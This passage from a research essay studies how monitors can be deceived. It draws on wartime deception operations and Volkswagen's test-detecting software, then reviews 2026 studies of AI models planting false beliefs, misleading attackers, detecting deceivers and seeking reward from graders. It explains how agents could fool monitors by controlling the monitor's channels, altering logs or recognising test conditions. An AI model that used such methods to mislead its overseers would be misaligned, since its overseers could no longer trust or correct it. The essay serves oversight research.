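Comparing rival forecasters removes much of the problem. Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, and the higher score wins. In the odd-and-even example, a rival that knew the pattern would gain an average of 0.37 nats a day on the monitor that always said 50%. After 20 days, the rival's score would typically be about 1,600 times higher. An uninformed forecaster can't help itself by randomising its forecasts, and has at most a 1% chance of its score ever reaching 100 times that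 of a fully informed rival.

The comparison needs at least one informed forecaster, because it can identify the best forecaster in a group without showing that any of them is good. It also can't distinguish between forecasters while their forecasts agree. If one monitor knows that an agent will strike in round 50 and another thinks the agent is honest, both will forecast good behaviour for the first 49 rounds and have the same score.

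Limits on computing power offer another way around Sandroni's theorem, which proves that a randomised strategy for passing a test exists but not that anyone can find it in time. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that an ignorant forecaster could pass some tests in every case only by solving problems believed to be too hard for any practical computer.

### Evidence the agent does not control

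A monitor can learn an agent's type much more reliably from evidence that the agent's behaviour does not affect. Mailath and Samuelson add such evidence to the game between the firm and its customers. After each sale, everyone sees a signal that depends on the firm's true type but not on its effort. The table, calculated from their formula, shows the average gain that a very patient ordinary firm can still count on from imitating the committed type.

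| How often the signal is wrong | Guaranteed average gain from imitation |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
| 22% or less | 0 |

The firm can always get 1 by choosing low effort, so a signal that is wrong three times in ten removes almost all the guaranteed benefit of a false reputation. The firm may still do better than the guarantee in some equilibria. If customers have come to expect low effort, a single high effort can revive their belief that the firm is the committed type, though this can't happen too often.

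For a monitor, the signal could be a record that the agent cannot alter, or a reading of an AI system's internal workings that the system cannot influence. Suppose one agent in ten is hostile and each reading is wrong 30% of the time. If an agent is hostile, the monitor will need about 20 readings, on average, to become 99% sure of it, however well the agent behaves in the meantime. This holds only if the readings are independent given whether the agent is hostile, so they must not all share the same flaw.

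## What the historical record of deception shows

A monitor gains most from evidence that the agent cannot influence, but it can misjudge which evidence that is. During the Second World War, German intelligence followed Allied plans through aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages and spies in Britain, which it treated as separate sources. By 1944 the Allies were writing or staging much of what the Germans received from all three.

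### The Double-Cross system

MI5, the British security service, caught the spies that Germany sent to Britain and persuaded many of them to change sides. British codebreakers helped by reading the messages of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. They broke its hand ciphers in 1940 and its Enigma machine cipher in December 1941. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998) reports that MI5 had identified every German agent in Britain by the end of 1941, and that more than 120 Abwehr agents worked for MI5 at one time or another. J. C. Masterman, a historian MI5 recruited for this work, later wrote that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

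The double agents earned the Abwehr's trust with true reports that did no harm. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) explains that a committee called XX, for "double cross", reviewed which facts the agents could give away. In one case the British checked decrypted German messages to make sure no submarine could reach a warship bound for Gibraltar, then had an agent report that the ship was on its way. German spies in Spain later saw it arrive, which made the agent look reliable.

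The Abwehr took these reports as evidence of loyalty, the same mistake that the monitor in the ten-observation example made about good behaviour.

The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, he became a false spy on his own initiative before MI5 took him on. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 28 sub-agents, some as far away as Ceylon. Just before the Normandy landings, the Allies let him warn Germany that they were coming. The warning looked like evidence of his loyalty to Germany, since a loyal British agent would hardly give away an invasion, but Thames & Hudson's *Garbo* notes that the Allies timed it to make no military difference.

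The Abwehr's trust in its agents became very hard to shake. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, retells a story from Masterman in which British intelligence tried to discredit one of its own double agents to make the others more credible. The Germans continued to believe the agent was loyal to them, however blatantly he behaved.

### Operation Fortitude

Operation Fortitude used these agents to protect the invasion of Normandy. Its northern half threatened Norway and its southern half the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England. The southern plan was meant to make Germany expect the main landing at Calais in late July and, after D-Day on 6 June 1944, believe that Normandy was a feint.

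Both stories needed armies that the Allies did not have. They created the First United States Army Group in eastern England, with 150,000 imaginary troops under a real general, George Patton. In Scotland, a small staff with radios posed as a Fourth Army of 250,000. The staff began transmitting on 22 March 1944, and three days later a German fighter attacked their headquarters, Edinburgh Castle, though this may have been a coincidence. The Royal Air Force guarded the real ships gathered nearby but occasionally let a German aircraft through to photograph them. Donovan argues that the story was hard to refute because agents, radio intercepts and photographs all supported it.

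Decrypted German messages, known as Ultra, showed the Allies how well the deception was working. By Bacon's account, Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army to move from Calais to Normandy on 9 June. Ultra revealed the order, and a double agent told the Germans that Patton's army group was about to sail for Calais. Hitler reversed the order on 11 June. Another intercept, displayed by Google Arts & Culture, confirmed that the German High Command still expected the main invasion near Calais. The Fifteenth Army waited there for an attack until 25 July.

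The deception was only partly responsible. Hitler and his senior commanders already considered Calais the most likely landing site because it offered the shortest crossing and the best air cover. Crawford's model of D-Day, described earlier, gives a strategic reason for making the feint there. Bacon adds a similar caveat about the Balkans, where another false threat helped hold 22 German divisions but partisans in Yugoslavia and Greece also kept them busy.

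Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the German forces along the Channel coast, noticed that German aircraft could easily photograph the area where Patton's army was supposed to be, while the air defences over the rest of southern England were almost impenetrable. Under the second view, a monitor should look for this kind of anomaly. But Germany had no response ready, and his doubt did not change where its divisions were stationed.

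The historical record also gives the first view some support, though not for the reason its defenders usually give. German analysts needed only to consider that Britain might control every spy they had in Britain, not to think many steps ahead. As long as they didn't consider this, each new report strengthened the wrong conclusion.

### Operation Cockade

A year earlier the Allies had tried something similar and failed. Operation Cockade consisted of three false invasions planned for September 1943: a British and Canadian landing near Boulogne, an American one at Brest, and a joint attack on Norway. The Allies hoped to pin down German troops in the west and draw the German air force into a large battle.

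The Boulogne plan called for 2,300 American heavy bomber sorties in two weeks. The American commander, Ira Eaker, objected that his force had flown only 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months. He got the commitment cut to 300, though his crews eventually flew 1,841. The Royal Navy refused to risk two battleships as bait. When 30 ships sailed towards Boulogne, neither the German navy nor the German air force responded. The Brest landing was even less plausible, because it would have been beyond the range of Allied tactical air support.

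Germany moved ten divisions out of France during the operation, which was meant to keep them there. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, believed the Allies would land at Boulogne and was angry to lose the divisions, but his superiors did not expect an invasion in 1943. Germany did keep 12 divisions in Norway, as the Allies wanted. It also came to believe that there were 51 Allied divisions in the British Isles, when there were 17. That error helped the successful Fortitude deception the following year.

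Bacon compares Cockade with five successful Allied operations, three of them Soviet, and credits the successes to seven factors. Bacon ranks control of the enemy's channels of information as the most important, followed by good intelligence on what the enemy believes. The other five are central control at a high level, sound technique, a clear military purpose, secrecy and enough time.

The first two factors cannot explain why Cockade failed, because the Allies had double agents and decrypted messages in 1943 too. The clearest differences were that Cockade's story was implausible and that the Allies would not commit the forces to make it look real. Because only one of the six operations failed, the comparison can't establish much more. It does support the third view's advice to look for evidence that an adversary could fake only by risking or committing a lot. The Allies would not risk battleships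 to pretend to invade Boulogne, although a real invasion would have justified the risk.

The German High Command may have seen through Cockade out of stubbornness rather than good judgment, because it had already made up its mind about 1943. It had also made up its mind about Calais in 1944, and that left it open to deception.

### Captured radios in the Netherlands

Britain was fooled in much the same way as Germany. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported resistance movements in occupied Europe. They made him keep transmitting to London under their control.

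SOE had prepared for the capture of its operators by giving each one a security check, a deliberate error that showed the operator was free. Lauwers's check was a mistake at every sixteenth letter, but he convinced his captors it was something else and left out the real one. London noticed the check was missing and carried on. Operators often forgot their checks, and poor reception garbled many messages, so SOE had become used to explaining such lapses away.

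The Germans used the radio link to arrange parachute drops and caught the agents as they landed. Each new prisoner brought another radio, codes and more information about SOE's procedures, and London's replies showed the Germans that SOE still trusted the network. The Germans caught more than 50 agents and killed most of them.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, grew suspicious for a different reason. Agents working in danger regularly made coding mistakes that left their messages unreadable, but those in the Netherlands hardly ever did. Their record was too clean, like that of the hostile agent that never makes a mistake. Marks could not persuade his superiors to act on his suspicion.

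Two captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland. The Germans radioed London that the two had changed sides, and the British authorities locked the agents up when they arrived in Britain. London nevertheless became more cautious, and on 1 April 1944 the Germans ended the deception with a mocking, unencrypted message.

The tests that the second view recommends worked here, but SOE had not fixed its response in advance, which that view also recommends. If a missing check had automatically stopped all further drops, London would have lost contact with some genuine operators who forgot the check, but it would have saved many of the others.

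### India's nuclear tests

In late 1995, American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India did not go ahead with the test. But by sharing the evidence, the United States also showed India which signs had given the preparations away.

India prepared more carefully in 1998. Its engineers worked mainly at night and returned heavy equipment to the same places before satellites passed overhead, so the site seemed unchanged. They hid cables and freshly dug sand, and scientists visited in army uniform. India carried out three nuclear tests on 11 May and announced them the same day. The United States learned of them from the announcement, although seismometers abroad had also recorded the shock.

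A satellite had photographed signs of the final preparations several hours before the tests, but analysts were not on alert and did not study the images in time. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah later faulted American analysts for assuming that India's new government would think as they did. The governing party had openly promised to make India a nuclear power. The analysts needed a better model of what India wanted, as the first view implies, but they also relied on satellites whose timetable India could work out.

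### Volkswagen's emissions software

The official US emissions test followed a published procedure, so Volkswagen did not need a leak or a captured agent to learn how its cars would be monitored. Each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars checked the steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and turned the emission controls fully on when these matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

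Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars on real roads, expecting to show how clean the models sold in America were. Their 2014 report found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators retested them and found little improvement. In September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

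| Case | What the deceiver knew | How it knew | What revealed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortitude | Which sources Germany trusted and what it believed | Double agents and decrypted messages | No second landing came |
| Netherlands | SOE's codes, radio schedules and drop procedures | Captured equipment and prisoners | Two agents escaped |
| India | What satellites could see and when they passed | The 1995 confrontation and predictable orbits | India announced the tests |
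| Volkswagen | The exact test procedure | Published regulations | Researchers measured cars on the road |

Under the third view, the rules are open but the choice of inspections stays secret, so the last two cases don't count against those rules. Volkswagen could tell when an inspection was under way, and India could tell when one was due. Unannounced tests on ordinary roads would have removed Volkswagen's advantage even if the company had known how often to expect them.

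### Teaching the monitor what to expect

Deceivers can also test a monitor to learn how it reacts. *Deception Through Perception* (Edmondson, 2020) describes how Egypt held military exercises along the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in 1973. The exercises showed Egypt how Israel would respond to a crossing, including where it would send its forces and how long they would take. The exercises also made Egypt's final preparations look like another drill.

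For years before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union had announced military exercises in Eastern Europe and then held them. The American warning specialists Davis and Grabo explain in their presentation *Deception* that many analysts therefore believed the Soviet Union when it announced exercises as cover for the invasion. Some later reviews still described these exercises as if they had taken place.

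Unlike Garbo's handlers, the Soviet Union may not have built this record to exploit it. But its past honesty gave it credibility that it could use once its aims changed. Such a change is a problem for any monitor that assumes, as the ℵ-IPOMDP does, that an agent's type stays the same. This is a reason to prefer a deterrent that does not weaken as good behaviour accumulates.

### How often deception works

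Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) was the first large count of military deceptions. It covers 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 and includes every strategic-level case Whaley could find in which surprise or deception played a part in opening a war, campaign or major battle. Whaley added a selection of smaller, "tactical" operations for comparison.

| | Strategic cases | Tactical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, and the victim was surprised | 49 | 25 |
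| Deception, but no surprise | 7 | 3 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |

By these figures, 88% of strategic deceptions and 89% of tactical ones achieved surprise. The victims had some warning in every case, and Whaley found that those who were skilled deceivers themselves did hardly any better. The British, for instance, still believed Hitler planned to invade more than a year after he had given up the idea. This suggests that understanding how deception works is not enough to protect a monitor from it.

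Davis and Grabo's presentation comes with a summary of a later lecture on the same data, in which Whaley claims that deception makes surprise eight times more likely. That figure deserves little weight, because the apparent benefit of deception depends on how many battles with neither surprise nor deception Whaley chose to include. He added 53 of them to the cases in the table, which meant that surprise occurred in 36% of the operations without deception. Wars contain a great many such battles, and if he had added 500, the rate would have been 6%.

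The 88% figure has a different weakness, which is that Whaley's search was better at finding successful deceptions than failed ones. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley recalls that only six of the cases were already labelled as deceptions when they came to light. About halfway through the research, Whaley made it a rule to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. Failed deceptions were harder to find this way, and may have left nothing more than an unused plan in an archive. If Whaley missed 50 failed strategic deceptions, the true success rate would be 46%.

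Undiscovered successes bias the figure in the other direction. The deception behind a surprise attack usually comes to light when the attack begins, but a fraud or a spy may never be discovered. Volkswagen's deception might still be missing from the record if nobody had driven one of its cars around California with measuring equipment in the boot, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain undiscovered.

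There are many books about Fortitude's success and very few about Cockade's failure, so anyone who judges from memorable examples will overestimate how well deception works. Heuer adds that people will also overestimate how common it is, because historians seldom write about operations that involved no deception.

### The cost of suspicion

Too much suspicion can mislead as badly as too little. Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fake, and the victims believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the victims rejected four as fakes. They judged only one of the ten sets correctly. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that badly only about one time in a hundred.

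Selection probably explains part of this. A victim that believes a genuine leak can prepare for the attack, so there may be no surprise for a historian to notice. But Heuer gives other examples of false suspicion. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and the two countries later made peace. The CIA also spent years unable to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine, and confined him for much of that time.

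According to Heuer, telling analysts to be more alert to deception does little good, because an alert analyst distrusts all the evidence and so relies more on existing beliefs. Evidence that contradicts those beliefs then looks most like deception. If the deceiver is reinforcing a false belief, the analyst will throw out the true reports and keep the false ones.

More evidence may not help either. Heuer cites experiments in which extra information made people more confident in their judgements without making them more accurate. People also tend to treat a source that is right 80% of the time as either completely reliable or worthless. Even after they learn that a source was false, the impressions it gave them persist, so a service that discovers one of its agents works for the enemy may go on believing much of what that agent reported.

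Heuer's main remedy is to write out several explanations, including at least one that involves deception, and ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours one over another. This amounts to estimating likelihood ratios. Analysts should also ask what evidence they would expect to see if an explanation were true, and whether any of it is missing. In September 1943, for example, the German navy might have asked where the battleships were. When the evidence is too complex for one analyst, Heuer suggests having a separate team argue that deception is taking place.

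This is a modest version of the first view. It calls for a wider list of explanations rather than deeper reasoning about any one of them. It also helps prevent the overreaction that the second view risks, because an anomaly has to fit the deception explanation better than an innocent one before it counts as evidence of hostility. Heuer expects it to make deception somewhat harder, but not to eliminate it.

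### Independent channels

R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry during the Second World War, came to the study of deception partly through practical jokes. He observed that telephone hoaxes are easy because the victim has only a voice to go by. A hoaxer who also had to look right, carry the right papers and know the right people would have far more chances to make a mistake. An imitation can't match the real thing in every respect, so an observer who examines it in several ways at once is more likely to find the flaw.

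But the same argument helps a deceiver who controls all the channels. When agents, radio traffic and photographs all agree, the observer takes the agreement as confirmation. Jones's advice therefore works only if the deceiver does not control every channel.

Suppose a German analyst thinks Calais and Normandy are equally likely targets and has several sources that each name the right one 80% of the time. The middle column assumes the sources are independent, and the last column assumes a 20% chance that the Allies control all of them and make them name the wrong target.

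| Sources that all say "Calais" | Probability of Calais if independent | Probability of Calais if the Allies may control them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 30% |

If an adversary may control the sources, three that agree are hardly better evidence than one. Ten that agree should make the analyst favour Normandy, because so much agreement is suspicious, as in the police line-up.

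An analyst might also have one source that the Allies certainly do not control, with the same 80% accuracy. If this source says "Normandy" and three doubtful sources say "Calais", the probability of Calais falls from 66% to 33%. An analyst who simply counted reports would see three against one and wrongly favor Calais.

In the Netherlands, the escaped agents were an independent source, but London imprisoned them because it believed messages from the radios they had come to expose. The road tests of Volkswagen's cars worked because regulators eventually gave them more weight than the company's explanations. An independent channel protects a monitor only if the monitor is set up in advance to take that channel seriously when it contradicts the others.

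Finding independent channels is harder than counting sources. Two AI monitors built from the same language model may have the same blind spots, and both may rely on the same logs. If the monitored agent can alter those logs, it can mislead both monitors at once, just as Garbo misled the Germans with reports from several sub-agents he had invented.

### How AI oversight differs from wartime intelligence

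Whaley's success rate measures how often deception succeeded when an enemy state, already at war, tried it, so it does not carry over to AI systems. The usual question for a monitor is what share of the agents it trusts are deceiving it, and that also depends on how many try. If 1% of agents try and 88% of those succeed, fewer than 1% of trusted agents are deceivers, assuming the monitor trusts all the honest ones. If half of all agents try, 47% are.

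Unlike the German High Command, which saw only one Normandy invasion, the developer of an AI system can run the same system thousands of times, erase its memory between runs and change one detail at a time to see whether its behaviour changes. This repetition helps only if the system cannot distinguish the tests from ordinary use. Regulators could test the same Volkswagen as often as they liked, but repeated tests on rollers gave the same false result because its software detected the test conditions.

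AI monitors can also get more practice than human analysts did. Davis and Grabo complained that real warning crises were so rare, and so scattered around the world, that few analysts learned from more than one. AI developers can stage as many deceptions as they want and train monitors on them, although a monitor trained only on staged deceptions may miss one that its designers did not think of.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. The Allies could read thousands of German messages a day, and the Germans in the Netherlands could see from London's replies that their deception was working. A developer can deny an AI agent most of this feedback by keeping the monitor's conclusions out of its reach and by not reacting to each suspicion in a way the agent can observe. This makes it harder for the agent to correct mistakes in its story, but it does not protect against an agent that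 already knows the monitor's method. Volkswagen's engineers could cheat on emissions tests without knowing what regulators believed about their cars, because they knew how the tests were run.

An AI agent may also need far less organisation than the wartime deceivers. Fortitude depended on coordination between intelligence services, armed forces and governments, and Cockade suffered when some of them would not cooperate, such as the admiral who was asked to risk two battleships. A single AI system can keep its story consistent without anyone else's cooperation. If developers deploy many copies, they may all behave the same way without communicating, as the emissions-cheating software in millions of Volkswagens did.

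## How well can present AI systems model and mislead an observer?

The formal models assume an agent that can predict what the monitor will conclude from its behaviour. An AI agent without the feedback that wartime deceivers had would have to rely on its theory of mind. Researchers measured several parts of this ability in 2026, but newer versions have since replaced most of the commercial models they tested. The most recent are GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the first two are not their developers' strongest models. The results therefore probably understate what the best current systems can do.

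### Planting a false belief

In the Sally-Anne test, a standard task in child psychology, Sally puts away a marble and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) put AI models in Anne's place. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without talking to anyone. For example, a model might have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. Some tasks combined two or three such goals, or involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

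Six models attempted 600 tasks, of which 440 involved at least one false belief. Forty people shared the same 600 tasks between them, after passing two practice tasks. The models also answered questions about who believed what in stories with the same outcomes. These are the success rates:

| | True beliefs only | At least one false belief | Questions about false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
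| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% | 7.3% |

The two oldest models, both versions of Claude Haiku, could give characters true beliefs about as often as people could, but almost never false ones. A character forms a true belief by seeing what happens, but to create a false belief the model has to keep something out of the character's sight. The three models in the middle of the table could usually say who held a false belief, but often could not plan the steps to produce one. GPT-5 was about as good at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them.

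GPT-5's success rate fell to between 60% and 70% when a task combined three or more goals, and it varied more across settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did. The task was also easier than misleading a monitor, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and never suspected anything, while a monitor chooses where to look. Slater and colleagues consider the ability to plan what other people believe almost certainly necessary, but not sufficient, for covertly pursuing a misaligned goal.

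### Questions that look deeper than they are

Researchers often test for deeper theory of mind by nesting beliefs in a question, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?". *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these questions are easier than they look. If Amy and Ben both watched the cake's last move, a model only has to remember where it went. If Amy saw the last move but knows that Ben had already left, the model has to track both that move, which determines what Amy believes, and an earlier one, which determines what she thinks Ben believes.

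You and colleagues turn this into a measure. For a question with k layers of belief, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. The question's effective order is the number of different events in the list:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

A second-order question about Amy and Ben has an effective order of 1 if they watched the last move together and 2 if Ben had left. In three published tests, You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the deepest questions. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of those in ExploreToM had an effective order of 2. In Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4. Slater and colleagues built their tasks from ExploreToM, so their second-order goals may also be less demanding than the label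 suggests.

You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The models answered these correctly:

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

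People also struggled in a small pilot, correctly answering 33% of the questions overall and about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order ones, though they could not reread the stories.

The low scores at higher orders are weak evidence that a monitor is safe, because most of the deceptions described so far need only one or two layers. The hostile agent in the ten-observation example only has to work out what the monitor believes about it. The scores also depend on the method used to answer the questions. GPT-6 Sol got 42% of a set of fourth-order questions right when it reasoned step by step, and 76% when it only had to record who saw what and an ordinary program used the record to find the answer.

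### People and models under inspection

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of AI models in two repeated games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and the employer was a program that chose whether to inspect. The program learned the employee's habits and accounted for how its inspections would change the employee's expectations. Each game lasted 150 rounds, and the table shows average earnings per round.

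| | Ordinary instructions | Asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27.3 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5 did about as well as people. The other models earned much more when they had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. Accurate predictions can't fully explain this, because only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which made it easy to catch by inspecting. When it had to make predictions, it switched between working and shirking in 39% of rounds. Becoming less predictable may account for much of its gain.

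The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of reasoning. People's average score per round fell by 0.03 points with each increase in the opponent's level, and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23. GPT-5's rose by 0.06, and it outscored people at every level. Sohail and colleagues fitted models of reasoning to the players' choices and found that GPT-5 tended to reason one level above whichever opponent it faced. People did this reliably only against the simplest opponent.

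The conditions favoured GPT-5, which could read a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory. The models were also old by the time the study appeared, because Sohail and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2025.

### Winning without understanding the opponent

A player can win such games by spotting patterns in an opponent's moves, without working out what the opponent believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguished these two skills in a two-choice version of hide-and-seek. The opponents included programs at depths 0, 1 and 2, whose beliefs the researchers could read directly.

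GPT-5.4 was given the record of play and estimated how likely its opponent thought GPT-5.4 was to make each choice. Over 216 decisions, its typical error was about 16 percentage points. Answering 50% every time would have produced a smaller typical error, about 11 points.

In a smaller test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 made the best choice 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimates of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% when the researchers told it the true belief. In another test of the same size, they gave it the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs, and it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 96.3% of cases. The model could use a belief and calculate one from known rules, but it was poor at inferring one from behaviour alone. Zhang and Sarkar's models had similar trouble in two of their four games.

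These results come from a very simple game, but they support keeping a belief-based monitor's method secret. An agent that knows how the monitor updates its beliefs and can see the same evidence may be able to calculate what the monitor currently believes, while an agent that has to infer those beliefs from the monitor's actions may do badly. This secrecy is unnecessary for a monitor that inspects at a fixed rate.

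Xie and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good play. Playing as the seeker against a depth-2 opponent, it went from losing an average of 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3. But in a small test, a model trained this way still estimated its opponent's beliefs less accurately than if it had answered 50% every time. Good results alone therefore don't show that a model understands its opponent, and a model that fails questions about an observer's beliefs may still act effectively against that observer.

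### Misleading an attacker that already knows something

Most deceivers face an observer who already knows part of the truth. *Playing Along*, which trained the "double agents" mentioned earlier, measures how well models can deceive such an observer. In its test, an attacker tries to get private information out of a defender in conversation. The attacker may already know, for instance, that Diana works in the operations division, and want to find out her department and team. The defender has to make the attacker believe a false answer. To do that, it must avoid contradicting what the attacker already knows, without being told what that is.

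Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker. The "hard" cases, about two-thirds of the total, are those in which the attacker started with some knowledge.

| Defender | Fooled the attacker, hard cases | Fooled the attacker, all cases | Identified what the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
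| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for identifying | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for both | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |

After training, a fairly small model did better in the hard cases than much larger ones. Rewarding the model only for identifying what the attacker knew tripled its success at deception in the hard cases, and rewarding it only for deception made it better at identifying what the attacker knew. Developers who train a model to understand its users could therefore also make it better at misleading them, even if they never reward deception.

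The link between modelling an observer and misleading it is imperfect. *Playing Along* also tested the defenders against an attacker that bluffed about how much it knew. The defender trained on both rewards correctly identified the attacker's knowledge in 28.7% of cases, down from 58.7%, and succeeded in 34.4% of hard cases, down from 42.4%. The defender trained only to fool attackers also became worse at identifying what the attacker knew, but it succeeded more often against the bluffer, in 45.8% of hard cases. A monitor that hides what it knows can be harder to read, but it may still be misled.

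### Finding the deceivers in a game

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a model for the opposite task, detecting deception. They used a simplified form of Avalon, a game in which two of five players are secretly "evil" and try to sabotage the group's missions. One of the good players, the investigator, has to name both of them. AVCORP contains 250 such games, with dialogue written mostly by language models. It labels which of 37 tactics each speaker is using and includes written examples of reasoning about what each player believes and what suspicious players want the investigator to believe. The mission outcomes were enough to identify both evil players in only 12 of the 250 games, so the investigator has to rely mainly on what players say.

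Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25.

| Detector | Games in which it named both evil players |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, same instructions but untrained | 12 of 25 |
| Random guessing | about 4 of 25 |

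With only 25 games, a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The results carried over only partly to 20 games played by people. Every trained detector was better than the untrained model at picking out deceivers round by round, but the trained detectors' final verdicts were right in only 20% to 47% of games, depending on the training. The untrained model's verdicts were right in 20% or 40%, depending on its instructions. Saad and colleagues have not tested the detector outside Avalon.

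The investigator in the game also knows that exactly two players are deceiving it, whereas a monitor has to allow for the possibility that no agent is. A monitor that always accused its two most suspicious agents would raise many false alarms.

### Inferring values from behaviour

A language-model agent's motivations and beliefs can be hard to infer from its behaviour even when the agent is not hiding anything. In his University of Idaho dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell*, Starace (2026) gave agents 36 profiles and had them play a text-based dungeon game. Each profile combined one of four motivations, such as gathering wealth or avoiding risk, with one of nine belief systems from *Dungeons & Dragons*, which range from good to evil. Starace then trained classifiers to infer the profiles from behaviour in 17,411 games.

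The classifiers identified an agent's motivation 98% to 100% of the time, but its belief system only 49% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine systems. Evil agents were easier to identify (60% to 72%) than good agents (18% to 60%) because they exploited others in distinctive ways. A monitor may therefore be able to tell what an agent is trying to achieve without knowing what it would be willing to do to achieve it. An evil agent that stopped exploiting others while observed would lose the feature that made it easier to identify.

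Starace next built an adversary that used these imperfect inferences to mislead the agents. Over 2,880 games, the share of agents that performed well fell from 71.6% to 57.8%. The adversary used true statements with misleading emphasis in 88.5% of its successful deceptions and made something up in 10.5%. A monitor that only checked whether statements were true would have missed most of these deceptions.

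### Doing what the grader wants

AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training favours those that score well. A model might learn to do the task as intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

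Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred some behaviour and that another party, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

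grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it and the other party does not − rate when the preferences are reversed

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without the tool.

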